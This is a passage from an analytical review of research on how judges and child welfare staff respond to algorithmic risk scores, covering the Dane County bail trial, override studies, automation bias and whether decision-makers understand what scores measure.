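Danser and colleagues found that the scores moved decisions moderately toward the tool's recommendations. Their main example is people with a new-arrest score of 5, the score of the 21-year-old accused of stealing a car:

| Decision for people with a score of 5 | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
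| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

Nearly all of the shift was toward bail of $500 or less. The county had hoped that better-informed decisions would reduce crime, missed court dates and time in jail, but none of these changed detectably. Across all cases, 28% of defendants were arrested again when the court saw scores and 27% when it didn't. Violent crime and the measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

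Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as best guesses. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on what defendants did. The researchers estimate that the kind of bail decision would change whether a person misbehaves for only about 5% of those arrested.

If the 5% estimate is right, even an excellent tool could hardly have reduced crime by changing bail. Showing commissioners the scores took signature bonds away from about 13 in every 100 people with a score of 5. If bail affects 5% of those 13, fewer than one person in 100 would behave differently. The flat crime rate is therefore weak evidence about how much commissioners relied on the scores. The change in bail decisions is better evidence, and it shows the scores had some influence.

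### Did the scores make the judge more accurate?

It is hard to tell whether scores improved judges' decisions because those decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see. If a defendant gets cash bail, nobody learns what would have happened with a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, and it affects every study that evaluates judges' decisions.

A randomized trial can measure how scores change the number of people who receive cash bail unnecessarily. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would have no new arrest if they received a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without scores. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of those 75 people without scores and to 57 with them, three more people receive cash bail unnecessarily when the judge has scores. Researchers can count the 60 and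 the 57, so they can calculate the difference without knowing the 75.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, applies this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The counts in the paper also show how far the judge followed the tool:

| | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a signature bond when the tool recommended one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
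| Set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| **Agreed with the tool overall** | **659 of 943 (70%)** | **716 of 948 (76%)** |
| **Set cash bail overall** | **238 of 943 (25.2%)** | **243 of 948 (25.6%)** |

Agreement between the judge and the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points. Without scores, the judge would have disagreed with the tool in about 30% of cases. Assuming the scores never led the judge to reject a recommendation that the judge would otherwise have followed, they changed the judge's mind in roughly one in five of those cases. Overall use of cash bail barely changed because increases for some defendants offset decreases for others, so looking only at the bail rate would make it seem that the judge had ignored the tool.

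The scores didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that seeing the scores made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Following every recommendation would have been worse than the judge's decisions, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who wouldn't have been arrested again without it. Llama 3, an open-source language model, also did worse than the judge, but this is weak evidence about the far stronger models of 2026.

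The comparison between judge and tool is clearer evidence against Dane County's recommendations than against the PSA scores behind them. The county's framework recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. A harsher threshold produces more false positives even if the scores rank people just as well as the judge does.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the cases in which a recommendation would have helped. Almost all had high scores for both missed court and new arrest, plus the violence flag. Even showing recommendations only in those cases would have lowered the judge's error rate by just one percentage point.

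### Courts where the effect faded

Most courts adopt a tool for everyone at once, so researchers have to compare decisions before and after the change. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced its risk assessment policy overnight, which provided a clear date for the comparison. Release on a nonfinancial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime before trial didn't increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

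Kentucky had a similar experience. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a 2018 evaluation by Megan Stevenson, who found that judges' use of the state's tool rose sharply and then fell just as sharply when official support for it waned. A record of decisions can't show whether judges stopped looking at the scores or kept looking but found them uninformative.

Another study of Kentucky, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a much larger effect in a narrower group of cases. Judges there already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cutoff, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of the study in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. The study found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal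 cases.

Judges already had the scores, so new information about risk doesn't easily explain the change. Albright thinks the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the tool recommended release. If so, the recommendation could have changed judges' decisions without changing their beliefs about defendants.

Existing habits also limit how much a tool can change decisions. In a survey on pretrial decisions, Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) gave invented cases to 146 American professionals, 8.3% of whom were judges. Participants were less likely to release a defendant without bail if the court had a traditional bail system or if the defendant had no lawyer at the hearing. Structured guidelines had no detectable effect on release or bail decisions.

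### Virginia's alternatives to prison

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommends alternatives to incarceration, such as probation, for people with low scores. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, judges often overrode the recommendations, and the tool's influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures from the recommendations, while judges tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

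Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They had to assume that the people judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for locking up those particular people, the true increase in reoffending would have been larger.

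A later study examined more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations made low-risk people 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% more likely for fraud and 6% more likely for larceny. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average for people who received such a recommendation.

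The Tulane team also compared reoffending among people for whom the tool had recommended an alternative to incarceration. About 14% reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with 25.71% when the judge chose incarceration. The lead author, Yi-Jen Ho, concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending.

That is possible, since people can lose their jobs and homes when they are jailed. But judges may also have incarcerated people who were riskier than their scores indicated, perhaps because of something in the file that the tool didn't count. Those people would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence, and the gap would be evidence that some overrides were well founded. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

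Both Virginia studies found a racial difference in how judges used the advice. In the Tulane study, judges treated Black and White defendants similarly on the basis of their risk scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, Black defendants were 6% less likely than similar White defendants to receive one, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. The tool did reduce the difference between men's and women's sentences.

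### How often New York City judges agree with their tool

New York City's Release Assessment estimates how likely a person is to return to court. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. For most people, the tool recommended release on recognizance, meaning release on a promise to return:

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges ordered release | Judges followed a release recommendation |
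|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% |

The 83% for misdemeanors doesn't show that judges relied on the tool, because they might have released most of those people without it. The 30% for violent felonies is more informative, because it shows that judges didn't treat the recommendation as decisive. In 41% of the violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, they set bail or ordered detention. The tool predicts only whether people return to court, so a judge who is thinking about the seriousness of the charge may not find it relevant.

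How often judges followed the tool's recommendations also varied by location and race. People charged with a nonviolent felony and recommended for release were 1.8 times as likely to be released in the Bronx as in Manhattan or Staten Island. When the tool recommended release in a violent felony case, judges followed the recommendation for 43% of White people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people.

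The Data Collaborative for Justice links the racial gap partly to double counting. Judges were less likely to accept a release recommendation for someone with an earlier conviction, an earlier warrant or no stable home. The tool had already accounted for criminal history and housing, so these judges counted the same facts against the person again. Green and Chen saw volunteers do something similar with past convictions.

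### What the 2019 meta-analysis adds

In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies to estimate how incarceration and reoffending change on average when courts and other agencies adopt risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event with and without a tool. The ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, so both were less common with a tool.

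Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but an odds ratio of 0.63 could mean a large change. If a court incarcerated 40% of people without a tool, the odds would be 40 to 60. Multiplying those odds by 0.63 gives an incarceration rate of about 30%. By the same method, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

The quality of the evidence is the bigger problem. More than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, such as a new bail law or extra money for supervision. If incarceration then falls, comparing the years before and after can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of the other changes. The weaker studies therefore can't show that tools routinely reduce incarceration by a quarter, and the Dane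 County trial found no reduction in days in jail.

### When a judge overrules the tool

Judges who frequently override scores may have good reasons, such as knowing that a defendant has just started addiction treatment, or bad ones, such as disliking his appearance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) investigated which is more common in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial tool. Bail judges there must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so their decisions are easier to evaluate than sentences, which must also reflect blame.

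A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one, even if both predict equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct among 14%, 16% and 18% of the people they release. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 20%. The method depends on extending the trend correctly, and other ways of extending it gave similar results.

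In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, without increasing the number of people released.

The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62 in the study, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to have come from information the tool didn't have. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford. The less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and court records showed that they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

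The less accurate judges also reacted more after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable drop in misconduct rates. The more accurate judges had similar experience and politics but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These judges did respond to the tool. Release rates dropped sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain, though people just above and just below that score had almost the same risk. Yet judges in this court also rejected many recommendations that they would have done better to follow.

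### What New York's earlier bail decisions suggest

Two studies of older New York City data help explain why overrides go wrong, although the judges in them never saw the algorithms the researchers tested. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a machine-learning model to predict misconduct, mostly missed court dates. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the study, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

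The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people when the charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. In simulations, following the model could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. A model that imitated the judges also did better than they did, probably because it applied their usual approach more consistently.

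A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have judged the risk accurately, though. The judge may want to be lenient with young people, or may have learned something in court that isn't in the data. To allow for both possibilities, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, asked whether any preferences of a specified kind, plus any unrecorded information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

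Rambachan and Ludwig found that at least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases between 2008 and 2013 treated high-risk and low-risk people too much alike, in ways the judges' preferences could not explain. This conclusion depends on which facts a judge may legitimately care about apart from risk. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several sets of facts, such as race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. If judges also cared about a defendant's family for reasons unrelated to risk, some apparent mistakes might be deliberate choices.

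The 20% is a minimum, so the remaining judges may not have predicted well either. It also doesn't justify replacing every judge's decision with an algorithm's. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan's related 2024 paper found that an algorithm did better where judges made systematic mistakes, but that the results of replacing all decisions depended on the weight given to detention versus missed court dates. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so these judges may decide differently now.

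These findings are more consistent with the Dane County results than they first appear. Kleinberg's and Angelova's teams compared people and algorithms at similar levels of leniency, while the Dane County study compared a lenient judge with harsher recommendations. The tools also differed, and a judge loses less by ignoring a tool that sorts people poorly.

### When judges bring up the score

Court records show what judges decided but not how they used the score. From July 2022 to July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and watched some hearings. The judges said they used scores selectively, for reasons that varied from case to case.

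Lack of time was one reason. A judge who liked to find out why a defendant had a high score also said that scores were most useful when he had just run into court and hadn't read the file. He could open the file and go straight to the number. Automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves, seems most likely in that situation, when the judge can't check the score.

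Other judges set the score aside when it conflicted with their view of the charge. One routinely dismissed high scores that she thought came from an old criminal record, including the score of a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he was accused of using a gun with an extended magazine. The tool didn't count the weapon, so she may have been right to consider it, or she may have focused too much on the current charge, as Kleinberg's team found judges did in New York.

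Scores also helped protect judges from political criticism. One judge admitted citing a score to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted locked up. Many worried about appearing in the newspaper after releasing a person who went on to hurt someone, but nobody held them to account for detaining a person who would have been harmless. Overriding a score could therefore hurt a judge politically only when the judge released someone despite a high score.

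The interviews can't show how common each practice is, and judges may not describe their own behavior accurately. But the interviews do show that the same judge may cite a score in one hearing and dismiss it in the next, so classifying judges as trusting or distrusting the tool can be misleading.

### Extreme scores in child welfare

Judges decide alone, so outsiders hear only the reasons they choose to give. Child welfare staff often decide in groups whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect, and their discussions show how they respond to a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. For a random subset, after their first discussion, staff saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be removed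 from home within two years.

Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". Their screen also showed the removal rate for each score (under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20), but in the transcripts they discussed only the score. A judge in Esthappan's study also found scores most useful when they were very high or very low.

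Staff accepted scores without criticism when they matched what staff already thought, and usually explained them away when they didn't, for example by arguing that a score gave too much weight to old reports or missed what had happened that week. Some of these explanations were sensible, since the tool didn't use the details of the current report. But because staff looked for flaws only in scores they disagreed with, they would have missed a wrong score that confirmed their first impression.

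Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. Both times, a high score led staff to act on a report they had planned to set aside. The staff knew researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their habits may have changed since.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County in which supervisors received scores, covering 4,752 referrals. The effect was again concentrated among extreme cases, but it was larger. Seeing the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. A tool can therefore be useful even if staff act only on its highest scores.

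*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, reports that decisions by newer workers matched the scores more closely than decisions by senior workers who had done this work before the tool existed. Nobody has shown that the same is true of judges, but if it is, a tool's influence could grow as people who have never worked without it join the bench.

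### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. They point to frequent overrides, the lack of improvement in Dane County and the declining influence of Virginia's tool. They say this should calm fears about automation bias, but they want longer studies and note that researchers have examined only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

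No court in these studies has let a tool make its decisions. Judges in New York City rejected most of the release recommendations they received in violent felony cases, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in their study overrode the tool too readily. The effects of scores in Texas, Kentucky and Virginia shrank over time, which suggests that judges were not coming to depend on them more each year.

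However, frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias. Suppose that in 10 of 100 hearings the score is misleading, perhaps because the record includes someone else's pending charge. The judge follows the tool in 8 of those 10 hearings and overrides it in 40 of the other 90. The judge would look independent to an outside observer, with 42 overrides in 100 hearings, but follows 80% of the misleading scores and only 56% of the sound ones.

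The court studies weren't designed to find mistakes like those eight. Angelova and colleagues measured how judges' results differ from the algorithm's. If a judge follows a bad recommendation, both make the same mistake and there is no difference to measure. The Dane County analysis counted errors of every kind, but it didn't identify hearings where the file gave the judge a reason to doubt the score. None of the studies tested whether a low score leads judges to skip a police report that mentions a threat.

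The review's conclusion also rests on averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. Dane County's overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, even though the scores had changed individual decisions. In a study of more than a million child maltreatment investigations in 121 US counties, Eiermann (2024) found that adopting predictive tools led staff to confirm maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor and high-risk children.

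Some of the evidence points directly to over-use. The judge described going straight to the number when he hadn't read the file, and Albright's marginal cases show that a recommendation can sway judges who already have the score. Neither proves that the resulting decisions were wrong. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the review's: judges don't generally defer to these tools, but researchers don't know how often judges follow a score they should have questioned.

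Decision records provide even less evidence of what judges think a score means. A New York judge who refuses to release a man with an old conviction, despite the tool's advice, may not realize the tool has already counted that conviction. Another judge may know this and believe the conviction deserves more weight than the tool gave it. The city's data would record both decisions as the same override.

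## Whether decision-makers notice the gap

Court records don't show how judges understand a score. Researchers have to question judges or listen to them reason aloud to learn whether they notice *the gap*, the difference between what a score means and what judges must decide under the law.

### Three things a judge might know

Suppose a judge sees a new-arrest score of 5 on the report about the 21-year-old accused of stealing a car. She might know that the score measures how often people with similar point totals had a new arrest of any kind after release. She might know how the score affects her decision, for instance that without it she would have released him with no monitoring. And she might know that the law requires her to decide something else, such as whether a curfew would be enough to keep other people safe.

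A judge can know any of these without knowing the others. A former statistician could interpret the score correctly and still treat it as the answer to whether the man belongs in jail. A judge who doesn't know what the 5 means could still see that she can't use it to determine whether a curfew would work. A judge who understands both points could still be wrong about how much the 5 has influenced her.

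Different evidence would show each kind of awareness:

| What the judge might know | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| What the score measures | She names the event and the period without help, and her estimate of how many people in 100 with that score have the event is close to the local rate |
| How the score affects her decision | Her own account of its influence matches the change researchers find when they withhold scores at random |
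| That the legal question is different | Given two defendants with the same score, she decides differently when a release condition would deal with the danger in only one case, and gives that as her reason |

Researchers have mostly used interviews and surveys, which record what judges say about scores. These answers may not show what judges understand, because a judge can repeat the official description of a tool without understanding it, and one who understands the tool well can still describe it loosely.

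### What users think a score measures

Some of the juvenile court staff who read about Michael seemed to misunderstand the tools used in their own jurisdictions. When McPhee and colleagues asked about those tools, 33 staff members, or 12.5% of those who answered, said their reports gave the percentage chance that a young person would reoffend. But 18 of the 33 worked in states, such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, whose tools had no data on such percentages.

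McPhee and colleagues suspect that some of these people mistook a percentile for a probability, much like someone who reads a COMPAS decile score of 8 as an 80% risk.

The researchers inferred the mistake from the state where each person worked and didn't check the reports, so some of the 18 may have been right. A county might have worked out percentages from its own records, or a probation officer might have added one. The 18 are also only about 7% of those who answered, and most of the sample were probation officers. The result shows that people who work with these tools can hold a false belief about what the reports contain, but not that most do. But the question could detect only one kind of mistake. Someone who knew that the report had no percentage, but took "high" to mean a 90% chance, would have answered correctly.

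Decision-makers can easily misread what a juvenile tool predicts. Some tools predict reoffending in general, while others predict only violent or sexual offenses. The studies behind them also count different things as reoffending, including new arrests, new convictions and crimes that young people report themselves. Michael's readers barely distinguished a new crime from a probation violation.

Working judges make this kind of mistake too. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting state judges to think aloud while deciding invented bail cases. The judges came from two states, had between 3 and 26.5 years of experience, and all worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). One judge objected to a score of 2 for "new criminal activity" given to a defendant aged 20 or younger with no criminal history,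 because he faced only one charge. The judge seems to have read the score as a count of charges, when it is a forecast. The defendant probably got a 2 because he was young. The scale's name may have encouraged the mistake, because "new criminal activity" could easily describe the crime he was charged with.

For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues asked judges in three American cities that had adopted the PSA early how they defined risk. The judges wanted to know about a defendant's record and past violence, whether the current charge involved a weapon or an injury, and what the victim had said. A weapon or an injury bears more on how serious a further crime might be than on how likely any new arrest is, so the judges meant something broader by "risk" than what the PSA's new-arrest score measures. One judge also mentioned substance abuse, housing and ties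 to the community, none of which the tool counts.

Some of their remarks suggest that they took a score as settling what one person would do. A judge who found it hard to release people accused of serious burglary said that data from a million cases showed "this person isn't coming back with another burglary". The data can't show that, because even among people with the lowest new-crime score in the New Mexico study, 8% had a new arrest or charge. Another judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. DeMichele and colleagues hadn't measured any of those figures, and in Dane County, Wisconsin, giving the judge the tool did not significantly improve accuracy. People speak loosely in interviews, so it would be unfair to treat either remark as a considered view.

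Other judges in the same interviews understood a lot. Some asked whether factors that predicted well in one place would do so in another. One wanted the predictions checked against local data, which is sensible because the rates behind a score vary a lot between counties. One judge pointed out that an earlier conviction partly reflects whom the police stop, search and charge, so men of color are more likely to have that risk factor in their next case. Another judge had "never given it any thought" and called the system objective.

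DeMichele and colleagues describe judges' understanding of the tools as limited overall. *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019), a qualitative study of sentencing in Virginia, found that some judges knew and valued the state's risk tool, while others didn't know what it did or what research it was based on. Yet in a survey of Virginia's judges in the winter of 2017–18, eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the tool. These findings are compatible because the survey didn't test what the judges knew. A judge who has seen the worksheet in hundreds of cases may feel familiar with it without knowing how the state chose its cutoff.

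### What judges know about their own reliance

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said that COMPAS had made no difference to the sentence, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Such an assurance is reliable only to the extent that judges can tell what influences them.

Evidence from outside the courtroom suggests that decision-makers may not notice the gap. The lay volunteers in Green and Chen's experiment were bad at judging both the tool's accuracy and their own. Among the police and legal professionals whom Kennedy and colleagues surveyed, people's opinions of algorithms were a poor predictor of how much weight they gave them. Neither group consisted of judges making real decisions, and a judge who uses a tool every day has more chance to learn how it behaves than volunteers seeing it for the first time. But judges rarely get the feedback they would need to learn this. A judge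 may hear about a defendant who committed a crime after release, but she can't find out what the people she jailed would have done.

The research on judges mostly concerns bail decisions made without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni in which judges said they weighed many things when setting bail, including the charge, the defendant's record, employment and local ties, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton with invented bail cases, a rule that used only two facts best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

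Dhami then turned to real decisions in two British courts, in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003). She compared two ways of predicting them. One model combined all the relevant facts and gave each a weight, roughly as due process would require. The other was a short series of checks, which might run like this:

1. If the prosecution opposed bail, refuse it or attach conditions.
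2. If not, see whether an earlier bench had refused bail or attached conditions, and if so do the same.
3. If not, see whether the police had done so, and if so do the same.
4. Otherwise, release the defendant without conditions.

Under such a rule, the first "yes" decides the outcome, and no job or family tie can outweigh it. The simple rule predicted the decisions better in both courts. Dhami called this "passing the buck" because the courts were repeating decisions that other people had already made.

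In Dhami's data, the decisions made before the judge's weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the case. This makes it less likely that judges agreed with prosecutors because both had weighed the same facts. Such agreement would let a rule based on the prosecutor's view predict well even if the judge had considered everything.

The finding may not extend to all judges. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tested the same kind of rule on 639 files from traffic courts, where professional judges sentence hundreds of offenders a year. They used the number of facts that worked best for each model, and they didn't reproduce Dhami's result. Sentencing a speeding driver is a different task from granting bail, and the judge may have no prosecutor's view on bail to rely on.

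According to *On getting inside the judge’s mind*, judges remain largely unconvinced by research into how they decide, and one possible objection is that researchers have pooled the decisions of many judges and so can't describe how any particular one thinks. That is a fair objection to models fitted to a whole court. Even for a single judge, a rule that predicts her decisions may not be the rule she follows.

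However, the mismatch between stated and apparent reasons also appears elsewhere in the law. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2006 study of American trademark cases, in which federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two brands. Two factors, the similarity of the marks and how closely the goods compete, seemed to account for nearly all of the outcomes. Judges who list many considerations may sincerely believe they used them all.

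This matters for scores because a score can influence a judge indirectly. In Dane County, the lawyers on both sides also received the PSA results. If a prosecutor asks for cash bail because of a high score and the judge follows that recommendation, the score has affected the decision, even if the judge never looked at it and could honestly say she pays no attention to the tool.

In the think-aloud study, which looked at judges who do see scores, several said they relied mainly on the charge and the defendant's history, and one said that she had "pretty much disregarded the risk scores". Two of those who put these details first also described deferring to the tool's recommendation. One accepted recommendations at either extreme and went back to the individual facts only for those in the middle. The other followed the recommendation when it was close to the judge's own view, for the sake of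 consistency. A third judge deferred even when the conditions seemed excessive, because the court had asked judges to follow the tool during what the judge called a pilot program, rather than out of trust in the score.

In DeMichele's interviews, the judges who most admired the PSA thought it would be especially useful to younger and less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they saw it as confirming decisions they had already reached. A judge and a tool that read the same record will often agree, so they may have been right, but a judge who sees the score before deciding can't easily tell whether it confirmed her decision or influenced it. When Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt surveyed 137 judges in 37 states, many thought their own judgment was more accurate than a statistical tool's at sentencing. The sample was small and not representative, but that belief fits poorly with the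 finding by Angelova and colleagues that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Whether judges see a different question

Yacoby and colleagues also tried to show judges how the tool worked. After a judge had decided a case, they gave her a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the tool's recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different. For the man with the stolen car, the explanation might be that a 23-year-old with the same record would get a milder recommendation. A judge could then see how much the recommendation depended on his age, and follow it less closely if she thought his age unimportant.

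At first, all eight judges read the changed facts as real. One saw a version in which a man had missed court once instead of twice, and asked whether that was now his record. Others were confused by a screen that showed changes toward leniency beside changes toward strictness, because the two couldn't both be true of the same man. After the researchers explained that the changes were imaginary, the judges ignored them and kept their decisions. The study takes its title from one judge's question about why something that hadn't happened should change the outcome.

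Confusing instructions might explain some of this, so Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all four could explain the idea back, but they still made the same mistake when deciding a case.

The researchers think legal training is the cause. Judges often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, for example whether a victim would have escaped injury if the driver had braked. They don't ask what would have happened if the driver had been a different person with a different past. So the judges treated an explanation of the tool as a claim about the defendant, and disregarded it when it turned out to be false of him.

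The judges' reaction could suggest either that they noticed the gap or that they missed it. They firmly believed their job was to decide about the person in front of them, which is close to noticing that a forecast for a group doesn't settle an individual case. But they also passed up a chance to learn how easily the recommendation could change, and only one judge saw a use for that information. If a single fact moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and might ask the lawyers more about that fact.

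The judges' comments on ordinary PSA reports bear more directly on the legal question. One said that a person accused of a sexual offense would probably be held on a high bond whatever the tool recommended. Another called the PSA "totally not valid for domestic violence cases". In DeMichele's interviews, several judges also wanted information in such cases that the tool didn't give them, including the police report, the victim's statement and a lethality assessment, which estimates the risk that an abuser will kill.

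These judges may have noticed only that the tool leaves out a fact, and not the gap itself. A judge who complains that the PSA omits threats might think that it would predict arrests better if it counted them. Or she might think that predicting arrests is the wrong task, because she has to decide whether a man will hurt a particular woman and whether a stay-away order would stop him. Adding threats to the scoring rules would address the first objection but not the second.

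One judge in DeMichele's interviews clearly made the second kind of objection. She described people who come to court again and again for public nuisance. The tool rated them a very high risk for missing court and didn't recommend release. She accepted that they would probably miss court, but thought that keeping them in jail for it was counterproductive and that judges needed other ways to resolve such cases.

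### Virginia's judges on risk as a reason for punishment

At sentencing, a judge can notice the gap by asking whether risk should count at all. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* reports a 2017–18 survey of Virginia's circuit court judges. Virginia requires a risk assessment for certain drug and property offenders to identify low-risk people for alternatives to prison or jail. The researchers wrote to all 161 judges, and 85 replied, an unusually high share for a survey of this kind.

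Eight in ten judges agreed that a sentence for these crimes should depend partly on the risk of another crime, not only on the seriousness of the offense and the offender's blame. For them, the score was relevant to part of the decision. The rest didn't endorse that principle. A judge who thinks a sentence should reflect only what a person deserves sees the widest gap between the score and the decision, because on that view even a perfect forecast is irrelevant. Such a judge was also disagreeing with the purpose of the law, since Virginia's legislature had taken the opposite view when it told the state's sentencing commission to build the tool.

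One judge's hostile comment was instead a complaint that prediction doesn't work. The judge paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don’t go to psychics." A judge with this view might rely heavily on a tool if someone proved it accurate, but a judge who objects to punishing people for future crimes would not.

The survey also found a practical reason to set scores aside. About seven in ten judges rated the local alternatives to prison as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that better ones would change how they sentenced. One judge reported a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. Such a judge might believe a low risk score, agree that risk matters, and still send the defendant to jail because the county has no treatment program.

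About half the judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and roughly a third said they usually did. Half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience. The bail research is a reason not to take these self-reports literally, and they are better evidence of how judges think they should use a score.

### Two readings of the same behavior

One interpretation is that users don't notice the gap. They believe their reports contain percentages when they don't, mistake a forecast for a count of charges, and treat a low score as a guarantee. Another is that many judges do notice the gap and discount scores because of it. The law requires them to consider the difference between a shoplifter and a man with a gun, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

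The second reading fits much of what judges do, including the judge whom Esthappan watched detain a low-scoring man because of an extended gun magazine. If it were the main explanation for overrides, judges should follow scores more readily where the legal question is nearly the same as what the tool predicts. Two courts allow a rough test of this. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues could lawfully consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which is what their tool predicted. They still overrode it often, and when they did, most of them predicted less accurately than the tool.

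DeMichele and colleagues list New York among the states that don't allow judges to detain people for dangerousness. New York City's tool predicts whether people will return to court, so its prediction is unusually close to the legal question. Judges there still followed only 30% of release recommendations in violent felony cases. They may have thought that someone facing a long sentence has more reason to flee, which would be a legitimate reason to doubt the tool. They may also have been worried about danger, in which case they departed from both the tool and the legal question.

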